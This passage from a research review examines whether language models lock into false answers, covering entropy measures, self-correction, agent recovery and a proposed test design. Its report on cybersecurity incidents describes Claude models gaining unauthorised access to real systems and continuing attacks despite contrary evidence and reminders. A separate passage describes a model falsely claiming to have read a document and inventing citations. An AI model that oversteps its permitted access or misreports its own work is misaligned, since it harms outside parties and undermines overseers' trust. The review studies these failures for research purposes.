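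The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the models had the right answer available. In about 80% of these failures, the first token matched the right answer and a later one went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts as support for Adam Smith, even if the model gave "Smith" no chance. A response also counted as false if it didn't match any name on a list, so a true answer in unlisted wording would count as false and would often begin with the right token. The last column avoids most of these problems, though a token like "Saint" can still begin many answers.

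Split wording, as in the cathedral example, explains few of the failures that remain in large models. In the typical case for Llama-3.1-70B, 99% of the right answer's probability was on a single token, and the wrong token was 1.45 times as probable as all the right answer's possible first tokens combined. Yeom and colleagues tried grouping variants of the same token and choosing the group with the highest total probability. This corrected only 2.4% of the failures with a wrong first token in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in Qwen2.5-72B.

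A ratio of 1.45 is a log-odds of 0.37, so these were close questions. If there were only two possible answers, the false one would have a probability of 59%. If the model's own assertion then added a k of 1.5 to the log-odds, as in the self-sustaining setting of the opening illustration, the probability would rise to 87% the next time the question came up. A feedback loop could therefore do a lot of harm on such questions, but this experiment stopped after the first answer and did not test for one.

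Phan's theory leads us to expect a marked difference between base and post-trained models. In fact the largest base models had commitment failures about as often, at 40% of false answers for Llama and 42% for Qwen. (The Qwen base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters had very few, at 2% or less, but they tended to begin with blank lines, so their first token was usually not part of an answer.)

Figures from Yeom and colleagues support the claim that post-training makes models surer of false answers. When a failure began with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose with model size in post-trained models, from 31% to 57% for Qwen and from 33% to 49% for Llama. It stayed near 30% in the base models for which they give figures. This can't be evidence of a loop, however, because the measurement comes before the model has written anything.

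Post-trained models' predictions also narrowed more at the next token. In false answers whose first two tokens matched the right answer, entropy at the second token averaged 0.10 in the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B and 0.67 in its base version.

Another result suggests that whether a model will answer correctly is largely settled before its first word. Yeom and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Before any output, the classifier scored between 0.64 and 0.84 for four post-trained Qwen models, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the state after one token improved the score by only 0.005 on average. The classifier may have been detecting hard questions, so the result doesn't show that the models had information about their own mistakes beyond how difficult the question was.

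### What repeated sampling can catch

Yeom's measure requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't serve as a detector in practice, whereas semantic entropy needs only repeated sampling. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of an error that semantic entropy would catch. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. If it kept giving these three dates equally often, the semantic entropy of its answers would be about 1.6 bits.

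The semantic entropy detector that Farquhar and colleagues built in 2024 misses errors that stay the same across samples, and how much this matters depends on how common such errors are. In Wu and Xiao's experiment with missing definitions, 41% of the errors recurred in all ten new samples. These errors have an estimated semantic entropy of zero, so a detector can't rank them above any true answer. Even if it separated all the other errors perfectly, its score couldn't exceed 1 − 0.41/2, or about 0.80. By the same arithmetic, the score of 0.58 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA would result if 84% of the errors looked just like true answers and the detector caught all the rest.

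A model that consistently makes the same error may still have the correct fact stored. Yeom and colleagues cite work by Simhi and colleagues (2025) on models that gave false answers with high certainty after showing they had the correct knowledge. They also cite Calderon and colleagues (2026), who found that even leading models fail more often because they can't recall a fact than because they never stored it. Such errors could matter a great deal for lock-in, since a model can defend a falsehood even when it has the fact.

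### Where the overconfidence comes from

Phan attributes much of the overconfidence to training that rewards confident answers, and cites Leng and colleagues (2024) as evidence. They found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Models trained with such rewards mostly reported the highest confidence, while models trained only on example answers reported a wider range.

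Stated confidence is different from the range of possible continuations, and rewards explain less of the change in that range. Yang and colleagues measured the range as a branching factor, using a story-writing task at successive stages of post-training. In one series of models, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 when developers trained a base model to imitate example answers. Further training on people's preferences lowered it only to about 2.17. In the OLMo-2 family, imitation had the larger effect on the 7B model and preference training had the larger effect on the 13B model. Imitation training doesn't reward confidence as such, although the example answers may sound confident.

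A few typical opening words may account for part of the narrowing. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, but let a smaller post-trained model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly, though more slowly on exam questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that narrow paths already exist in base models and that post-training mostly steers models onto them. This fits badly with Phan's picture of post-training as shaping the landscape, but it supports the more basic idea that a few words can restrict what comes next.

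Kalai and colleagues mainly blame grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% sure. Developers who optimise for the usual tests therefore encourage models to guess. Confident guesses that vary between samples would produce Phan's signature without any feedback loop.

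They trace the errors themselves to basic training. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and let m be the share that a base model would misjudge, going by the probability it gives each statement. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least

2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements it could make, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern helps the model to tell them apart, so for birthdays it has never seen, m is close to 0.5 and almost every date it states will be wrong. A related result covers rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

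The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on a model writing one word at a time. They argue that, statistically, this matters no more than people speaking one word at a time, though they allow that a particular design can add further errors. Their argument explains first errors without relying on a feedback loop, but it doesn't address whether writing an error makes a model more likely to repeat it.

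Comparisons of base and post-trained models confirm that post-training can make confidence less informative. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares three such pairs on question answering. Post-training changed the models' confidence but hardly changed their accuracy, and it made their answer probabilities less well calibrated. Their explanations also became more alike across samples. In Yeom's experiment, output probability separated true from false answers with a score of 0.75 in the base Llama-3.1-70B and 0.72 in the post-trained version. For Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 0.78 and 0.71.

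Post-training can also improve calibration, which counts against the idea that confident writing removes a model's uncertainty about the fact. Phan describes an experiment in which Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) had a model write an answer, then give a confidence score in a separate step, and rewarded it for scores that matched its reliability. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy held steady. Phan takes the need for a separate step as evidence that the loop is too strong to correct during writing. The result also shows that a model can write an answer confidently and then report accurately how likely it is to be wrong.

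*Instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* suggests that models tend to treat their own words as fully reliable testimony. If so, the task should have been difficult. But the model was specially trained for it, so its success doesn't show that ordinary models can do the same. In Nam and colleagues' experiments with planted answers, models did become more certain as the same answer appeared more often.

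### Confidence during reasoning

Extended reasoning gives a model more of its own text to condition on, so it should have fewer options by the time it reaches an answer. Length doesn't fully explain the narrowing, though, because Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models had lower branching factors than ordinary assistants at the same point in their output, from the earliest tokens onwards.

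Whether a model's confidence during reasoning indicates a correct answer depends on how the model was trained. In mathematics, the confidence of models trained by reinforcement learning becomes informative only after they have settled on an approach. With on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own attempts, confidence is useful early in the reasoning, but later it can be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

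Training can also remove useful expressions of doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues studied models that learn from their own reasoning. This training often shortens the reasoning and improves results, but it can worsen performance in mathematics. They attribute the loss to models expressing less uncertainty as they work. When the teacher, a version of the same model, was given rich information about the problem, it expressed little doubt, and the student learned to do the same without having that information. This fits Phan's view that hedged text can keep alternatives open, although the harm was to problem-solving and not to a model's response to contrary evidence.

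### Phan's predictions so far

Phan made twelve predictions and stated what result would refute each. One is that token entropy spikes just before an invented claim and then collapses. Another is that no such spike occurs when a model agrees with something for good reason. Yeom and colleagues provide a partial test of both, using 500 full-sentence answers to factual questions from Qwen3.5-9B. In both true and false answers, entropy peaked at the token where the answer appeared, and the peak heights of the two groups overlapped considerably. This supports the first prediction and counts against the second, at least for factual answers. A spike seems to mark where the model selects an answer, whether the answer is correct or not.

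(The same 500 answers can't show whether the truth was available in long answers. The main text puts the average probability of the right answer at 0.77 when the model gave a false one, while an appendix describes it as near zero.)

A third prediction is that when a base model has no good answer, both its token entropy and its semantic entropy stay high, while a post-trained model shows low token entropy and high semantic entropy. The results partly support this, since base models have more options at each token. But their options also narrow as they write, and large base models had commitment failures about as often as post-trained ones. A full test would require measuring both entropies on the same answers, which none of these studies did.

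The evidence on the other nine predictions is thinner.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| In invented answers, token entropy falls while semantic entropy stays high | No direct test |
| Confident sentences narrow the options more than hedged ones | Options narrow as text grows, but nobody has compared the two kinds of sentence |
| Starting with a hedge keeps uncertainty high and reduces inventions | No direct test |
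| Collapse is most common on questions the model can almost answer | Some support from tests of agreement with users, but no entropy measurements |
| Honest uncertainty fades over a long text | Some support from debates in which models became more confident |
| The gap between the entropies widens during post-training | The branching factor falls, but nobody has measured the gap |
| Flattery early in an answer makes invention later in it more likely, and the reverse | No direct test |
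| The type of uncertainty determines the type of failure | No direct test |
| Longer reasoning makes models more confident but no better calibrated | Mixed, and dependent on the training method |

Independent researchers could test whether the gap widens during post-training by measuring both entropies on versions of a model saved at each stage. Phan thought that only laboratories could do this because it requires those saved versions, but OLMo-2's are public, and Yang's team used them to follow the branching factor. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trace the variety of the newer Olmo 3's output through three post-training routes.

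## Can a model leave a false path?

Self-stabilisation makes an error more likely to continue, but it amounts to lock-in in the strong sense only if models rarely recover. Researchers have studied how often models recover by altering a model's internal state mid-answer, asking models to check their own work, and tracking what agents do after a mistake.

### Pushing a model off course and back

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that a model can easily start giving a false answer but has difficulty returning to a true one. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts, including plain facts, sums, false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and things that don't exist, such as "the Krasnov Effect". The model completed each prompt 20 times, and software labelled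 each completion true, false or unclear by searching it for particular words.

On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two true and at least two false completions. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it was right 3 times (Naypyidaw) and wrong 17 times (for instance, Yangon, the former capital). Each prompt's wording stayed the same across its completions, so only random sampling determined which were true and which were false.

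Akarlar used prompts of this kind for activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a true and a false completion of the same prompt, and save the model's internal values at every layer for every token.
2. Replay the false completion up to a chosen token, usually the first one the model wrote.
3. At one layer, replace the values for that token with those from the true completion.
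4. Let the model write the rest, and check whether the result is now true.

Swapping the two completions tests the opposite change, from true to false. At the most effective layer for each direction, patching corrected 33.3% of false runs and corrupted 87.5% of true ones. The averages across all 28 layers were 16.0% and 68.5%. Each condition had only 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, so the peak rates correspond to 8 and 21 trials.

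### What a fresh start would produce

This asymmetry is evidence of a basin only if the patch did more than make the model start again. Akarlar tested this for corrections with three controls. Sampling the prompt again gave a true answer 10.4% of the time. Patching in values from a different prompt's true completion, or from another false completion of the same prompt, each gave one 12.5% of the time. Patching at the best layer did better than all three controls, although the comparison with the different prompt fell just short of statistical significance.

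There were no such controls for corruption. The natural control would be to patch a true run with values from another true run and count how often the result turned false. Akarlar instead compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of fresh samples that were true, which is the wrong baseline for a change towards falsehood. False answers were already common, making up 297 (55%) of the 540 completions of the 27 prompts, while 175 (32%) were true. True answers were rarer on the eight prompts used for patching, so false ones may have been even more common there.

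Suppose 10% of fresh samples were true, 70% false and 20% unclear (the last two figures are invented). A patch that only made the model start over would then correct 10% of false runs and corrupt 70% of true ones. These rates are close to the averages Akarlar found, and they would arise without any basin.

The small samples add to the uncertainty. Akarlar patched layer 20 at the first token in three sets of trials, and the correction rates were 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%. The corruption rate at the same place was 87.5% in one set and 58.3% in another. Akarlar argues that correction needs sustained intervention, because patching four consecutive tokens raised the rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. But patching a single token had reached 29.2% in another set, so most of that rise could be noise. Akarlar recommends at least 100 trials per condition in future work.

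The 27 prompts contained no evidence against the false answers, and 13 of them included a false statement. In one completion that counted as true, the model corrected itself without help. After the premise about the Amazon, it wrote "it is called the Amazon River", and a few words later it wrote that the river does not flow through Europe.

Another of Akarlar's results supports the second view. Akarlar recorded the model's internal state after it read each prompt but before it wrote anything, and trained a simple predictor to estimate from that state how often the model's completions would be false. For prompts left out of the training, the estimates correlated with the actual rates at 0.776, so about 60% of the variation between prompts was predictable before the first word.

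But the predictor largely failed within each category. The correlation was −0.05 for things that don't exist, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for plain facts, and none of these was statistically significant. The predictor had mostly detected the type of prompt. We may therefore be able to tell from a model's state after reading a prompt that it tends to invent answers to that kind of question, but we still wouldn't know which of its 20 completions will go wrong.

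### How often agents recover

Akarlar's patches show how a small model responds to an artificial push. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how larger models respond to their own errors. Their 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across several applications contained 1,403 errors, such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the booking form. The agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without help.

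On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks, but the records of those tasks included no screenshots, which may have hidden some recoveries. Half of all recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively.

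These figures don't fit a constant chance of recovery, like the r in the earlier formula for errors that can be undone. A chance of about 30% per step would give a median of two steps, and fewer than one error in a thousand would last 20 steps. But 45% of errors on desktop tasks were still unresolved when the record ended. Some records may have ended soon after the error, but the pattern suggests a mixture of errors that agents fix quickly and errors they rarely recover from. Errors in the second group might sustain themselves, or the agents might not have known how to do the task.

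Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from the next. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from a later one in 76.0% of cases when it was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Wrong totals in a model's history make further wrong totals more likely, so a successful correction in the history might encourage more corrections. But Duan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also recover more often from the types of error they repeat because those types are easy to fix.

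An agent also sees the result of each action on the screen, which gives it new evidence. Recovery in these tasks therefore depends on noticing this feedback, which a model that only rereads its own answer does not get.

### When checking an answer helps

Self-correction usually means asking a model to review its answer and revise it if necessary. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the early research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no consensus on when this works. Part of the difficulty is that reviewing can correct some wrong answers while changing other answers from right to wrong.

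Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, separate the two effects. Their error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, and their error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If Acc is the accuracy before the review, the accuracy afterwards is

Acc + (1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR

The review therefore helps only if

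ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc)

The table shows this calculation for 100 answers, using an invented ECR of 20% and EIR of 5%. The ECR is four times the EIR in every row.

| Accuracy before | Ratio needed | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 76.25% |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | 4.75 | 91.25% |

The same reviewing behaviour can improve a mediocre set of answers but damage a good one. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that at 95% accuracy, where there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, an EIR above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every error.

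If both rates stay constant, repeated reviews move accuracy towards ECR / (ECR + EIR), which is 80% in this example, whether it starts above or below that level. In practice the rates can change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-checking fixed more answers than it broke, but that models became worse at recognising the right answers still under review. Selection could explain this, because a right answer stays under review only if the model has judged it wrong. After a few rounds, the right answers that remain are those the model finds hardest to recognise.

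Liu and Meng tested several models on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Only o3-mini (+3.4 percentage points), Claude Opus 4.6 (+0.6) and o4-mini (0) did not lose accuracy, and all three had an EIR below 0.5%. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

Requiring GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it lowered its EIR, the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The gain is so small because the model still fixed hardly any wrong answers. This gives some support to the idea that errors persist when a model gets no new evidence, although the model may also have failed to correct them because it didn't know the right answers.

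A fall in accuracy, by contrast, is almost no evidence of whether errors persist. Reitich reanalyses an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right before reviewing its answers and 183 afterwards. Any number of the nine original errors, from none to all, could have been corrected, while between 8 and 17 right answers became wrong.

In a second procedure, GPT-4 revised only the answers already known to be wrong. It fixed four of the nine errors, which raised its score to 195. It made no new mistakes because it did not revise its correct answers.

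One possible reason for low correction rates is the self-correction blind spot, a model's tendency to miss an error in its own output but fix the same error when it comes from someone else. Models showed this tendency in the earlier test with planted arithmetic errors, but that test counted how often they explicitly rejected the error, not how often they answered correctly.

### Apologies without change

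A model can also admit an error and then make it again. Jadad (2026), in *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It*, calls this pattern "helicoid dynamics", after a spiral surface. Between December 2025 and February 2026, he held long conversations with seven systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about a child's skin condition, a large investment and an interview about his own life. He told the systems in advance which failures to avoid and pointed out each failure when he saw it.

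All seven systems described their mistakes accurately and promised to change, but in his judgement they then repeated the mistakes in a more sophisticated form. In the investment conversation, he objected that a model was planning a business strategy before checking whether anyone would buy the product. The model agreed and explained how to check demand, but returned to strategy in the same reply.

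Jadad presents the work as a source of hypotheses. He held all the conversations himself and does not report how often corrections succeeded. The published excerpts are reconstructions that keep key statements word for word. He also set a demanding standard for correction. In the interview conversation, a model invented details of his life, then offered to search their earlier conversations or take more information from him. He counted the offer as another failure because the model asked how to proceed instead of proceeding.

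The systems said that their training or design prevented them from changing. These explanations are weak evidence, because models have no reliable knowledge of their own design, and these systems had just spent a long conversation discussing their failures. Most of the repeated errors were also habits, such as elaborating too soon, rather than particular false statements. The skin case came closer to lock-in. A rash had shrunk under an antifungal cream, and the user regarded this as decisive. The model agreed but kept listing other possible diagnoses.

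Konishi's *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single conversation with an unnamed model. The model claimed to have read a scientific document and cited page numbers and sections that did not exist. When challenged, it apologised, said it had now read the document, and invented new details. Konishi calls this the False-Correction Loop and attributes it to training that rewards coherence and engagement over accuracy, although we can't tell from a conversation alone how a model was rewarded.

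Here the model changed the details but kept falsely claiming that it had read the document. If it couldn't open the document, it had no correct details to give and could only correct itself by saying so. That resembles Phan's account of post-training, in which it is harder for a model to admit ignorance than to give another confident answer. But a model that repeats such a claim whenever it is challenged may be making the same choice each time, uninfluenced by its earlier claims, as the second view holds.

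The agents' records also show that admitting an error and escaping it are separate. In 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues counted, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that wastes time switching between two product pages, then chooses the right product without mentioning the delay.

### Reasoning that exposes an error or defends it

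Extended reasoning can help a model find a mistake before it answers, but it can also lead the model to justify the mistake. It protected Qwen3 models from wrong running totals, but they still lost accuracy when they had to go through a wrong draft. Researchers can check when a model settles on its answer to find out whether it is using a passage of reasoning to find a mistake or to justify one.

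Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times, and calculated how often this matched its final answer. In one example, the share of matches rises from 12% to 99% as the reasoning proceeds. In others it is high from the start, so the reasoning can't have produced the answer. The researchers call this premature confidence.

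They sorted the cases by the rank correlation between agreement and the position of the cut, which is near 1 when agreement rises steadily, and counted anything below 0.4 as premature. This measure depends on whether agreement rises, not on where it starts, so in some of the premature cases the model may have wavered throughout.

Two models with 32 billion parameters made more reasoning flaws when they became confident prematurely. On common-sense questions, they averaged 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when confidence built up gradually. On three harder sets, they made only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws. Premature confidence was also linked to more flaws among correct answers. On legal reasoning questions, prematurely confident reasoning overlooked strong evidence in the question 4.5 times as often, which is the result closest to lock-in.

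Another language model, o3-mini, flagged the flaws, and not all are convincing. In one example, the model being tested had to choose the idea that a certain James would dislike. It reasoned that he would probably favour "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but rejecting an option because James would like it is a sensible way to answer.

Early commitment of this kind fits the second view, because the model has settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. Gradual commitment is harder to interpret. The model's confidence could rise along the same curve whether its reasoning was uncovering the truth or each sentence was making the next one more likely. The comparison does show that the worst reasoning tended to come from models that had settled early.

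Gai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to penalise reasoning in which confidence was high early and reward reasoning in which it grew. On hard versions of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose by 42 points, to 3.2 times its level under ordinary reinforcement learning. That implies a rise from about 19% to 61%. The share of flawed reasoning fell by 48 points. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 6.6 points.

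Premature confidence is thus partly a product of training, and developers can reduce it. The benefit was greatest for larger models and harder problems, where premature confidence was also most common. The researchers suggest that models seldom produce gradual reasoning on hard problems, so ordinary training has little of it to reward. These tests measured problem-solving, however, and no model was shown a contradicting document after stating a falsehood.

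The timing of a change in direction may matter too. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured instability as token entropy plus the change in the model's probabilities from one token to the next. In small models, a peak in instability early in an answer often preceded a correct result, while a similar peak near the end more often preceded a wrong one. They suggest that a model needs time to settle after changing direction. But their main experiments stopped every answer after 128 tokens, so a model that changed direction late may just have run out of tokens.

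### Early and late evidence

A correction always comes after the error, so lock-in would be more likely if models gave early evidence more weight than late evidence. Researchers can summarise this tendency in a single number. In the version used in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the weight of a piece of evidence depends exponentially on its age. With d as the age in rounds, the weight is proportional to

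exp(−βd)

If β is zero, all evidence counts equally, as it should when nothing has changed. If β is −0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago counts 2.7 times as much as the newest evidence, and the paper calls this weighting "stubborn". If β is +0.1, that older evidence counts 0.37 times as much as the newest, and the weighting is "forgetful".

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, whose games Phan cites, found stubborn weighting in several models that answered without extended reasoning. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) likewise found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured earlier items, but the strength of this preference varied about fivefold depending on how the prompt presented the items.

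Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found the reverse. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard series had 40 letters, split roughly 22 to 18. They compared many series to estimate how strongly a letter at each position affected the answer. Without extended reasoning, the last few letters had by far the most influence, and the models did slightly worse than guessing, judged by the probability they assigned to the correct answer.

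The difference may have to do with commitment. Xue and colleagues fixed the models' reply to "WAIT" until the last letter, so the models had stated no opinion that later letters could contradict, whereas a player in a game makes choices along the way. The first view predicts more stubborn weighting in the game, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the results to confirm that view.

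Extended reasoning reduced the excess weight of early evidence in the games study and made the weights nearly equal in the counting study. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models recounted the letters and sometimes checked the total. If each sentence mainly strengthened an initial leaning, reasoning should have made the weights less equal. Reasoning seems to help when the model returns to the evidence.

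Feedback on past answers was less helpful and did not lead the models to go back and count. In a second experiment, they played ten counting games in one conversation without extended reasoning and were told after each game whether their answer was right. Over the games, they assigned less probability to the correct answer and relied even more on the latest letters, yet became more confident.

### When the instructions are wrong

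Rechecking the evidence helps only if the model reads it fairly. Anthropic investigated a serious failure to do so in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

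One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, generally kept describing its surroundings as simulated through nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from its tools, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had attributed 72% to the simulation and clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It had not addressed whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

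Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The separate copies had to answer a question that the original model often never raised. They also saw neither the instructions nor the original model's earlier reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of the two biased how it read the evidence.

In a test that bears more directly on the model's own text, Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 must not touch systems outside its task, then let it continue. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already begun it. However, the reminder could have lost influence simply because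 it was further back in the text, much as early letters did in the counting task.

A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, eventually recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always stopped when they wrote that its surroundings were real, never stopped when they wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and stopped in 14% of attempts when the opening was neutral.

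One sentence in the model's own reasoning could thus decide whether it left the false path. The model's own text had a strong effect in both directions, so its dependence on that text might sustain an error but could also end it. Anthropic doesn't report what effect the same sentence would have had in a user message, so the result may depend more on how plainly the sentence was worded than on its place in the reasoning.

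A model's stated beliefs can also change without its behaviour changing. During the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of attempts in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet kept it from its original route every time, and in 22% of those attempts it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic questions whether the model's stated belief was entirely genuine. If it was not, the model went ahead partly because it was determined to finish the task, and evidence about its surroundings would not change that.

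The false premise in these incidents came from the instructions, whereas lock-in as defined here starts from a falsehood in the model's training. Two parts of the supplied context contradicted each other, and the models mostly followed the earlier part. Something similar may have happened with Gemini 3 if, as Karpathy suspected, its system prompt was out of date.

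## How to test for lock-in

A test that separates the three views must start with a falsehood the model learned in training. The model states the falsehood, reads good evidence against it and answers again. The researcher then compares this answer with the one the model gives when it hasn't stated the falsehood first. No experiment so far has included all these steps, but anyone who can use a chatbot can run a simple version.

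### The same passage in two conversations

Suppose that a museum appointed a new director, Marsh, after a model's training data end, and that the model still names the previous one, Brandt. (The museum is invented.) The researcher writes a short news report of the appointment and holds two conversations:

1. Ask who directs the museum. Once the model has answered "Brandt", show it the report and ask again.
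2. In a fresh conversation, show the model the same report and ask the question once.

The researcher runs both the fresh and the continued conversations many times and counts how often the model names Marsh. If it names Marsh in 85% of the fresh conversations but only 40% of the continued ones, something in the earlier exchange made it less responsive to the report. If both rates are 40%, the earlier answer made no difference, and the model's prior or the little weight it gives the report must explain why it often fails to name Marsh. If both rates are 85%, the model usually recovers from its earlier answer.

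Kumaran and colleagues found a gap of about this size in their experiment on the latitudes of cities. After receiving contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 85.0% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible, a difference of about 2.2 in log-odds. However, most of the first answers were right, and the advice was only the opinion of a fictitious adviser.

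The passage's success rates in fresh and continued conversations are comparable only for the same fact. A model states a falsehood most often where its prior for that falsehood is strongest, so pooling different facts would leave the continued conversations with a larger share of facts that are hard to correct. The passage would then seem less effective after the false answer even if that answer had no effect.

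A continued conversation also has an extra turn and repeats the question, so *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares three histories: the model's own correct answer, the reply "I have noted the question.", and no history at all. In one model, the number of correct final answers fell from 41 to 32 out of 46 when its own correct answer was in view. This is the opposite of what self-stabilisation predicts, but the final prompt included an instruction to disregard "any prior claims", which the model may have applied to its own answer. The difference was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

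### Varying the evidence and the earlier reply

A fuller test varies the evidence and the model's earlier reply independently, which statisticians call a factorial design. It has six steps:

1. Collect a few hundred facts about which the model is probably wrong. Office holders, sporting records and software versions may have changed since its training data end, and common misconceptions are another source.
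2. Ask each question 20 times in fresh conversations without evidence, and keep the facts on which the model usually gives the same false answer. Then estimate the strength of the prior from new samples, because some facts will have passed the selection partly by luck.
3. For each fact, find or write a reliable passage that gives the true answer, and a control passage of the same length and style on another subject.
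4. Prepare five versions of the model's earlier reply, as in the table below.
5. Combine the two passages with the five replies, which gives ten conditions. End each conversation with the same question and record whether the answer is false, true or something else.
6. Repeat the conditions with a false or true reply, but attribute the sentence to another writer.

| Earlier reply | Example | What it controls for |
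|---|---|---|
| False | "The director is Brandt." | (the condition of interest) |
| True | "The director is Marsh." | Whether own text also stabilises the truth |
| Hedged | "It may be Brandt, but I'm not sure." | Confidence of the wording |
| Neutral | "I have noted the question." | The extra turn |
| Missing | No earlier exchange | Any effect of the neutral reply itself |

Because the model already tends to give the false answer, the researcher can copy the false reply from the model's own answers in step 2. This avoids a weakness of most experiments with planted errors, which give a model mistakes it might never make.

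That weakness can matter a great deal. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message and counted how often the model went on to reach the correct answer. His measure of the self-correction blind spot is

1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

Tsui found that 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning were, on average, 64.5% less likely to recover from their own errors than from a user's. At that rate, a model that recovered from 90% of a user's errors would recover from about 32% of its own. But when Tsui presented errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know the right answers. In a lock-in test, the passage supplies the right answer, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for a failure to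 correct an error.

Comparing how a model handles its own errors with how it handles a user's errors also needs care. In Tsui's experiment, when the error was in the model's own answer, the model was continuing that answer and could end it there, whereas an error in the user's message came before a new reply. Tsui points out that his design can't separate the effect of the error's role (model or user) from the effect of its position. A researcher could separate them by keeping the sentence in the model's turn while telling the model that another system wrote it, and by quoting the sentence in the user's message as something the model had written earlier.

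Kumaran and colleagues tried a version of this by telling the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Seeing that answer then no longer had an effect. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is some of the best evidence that authorship itself can matter, although the model was only choosing between two latitudes.

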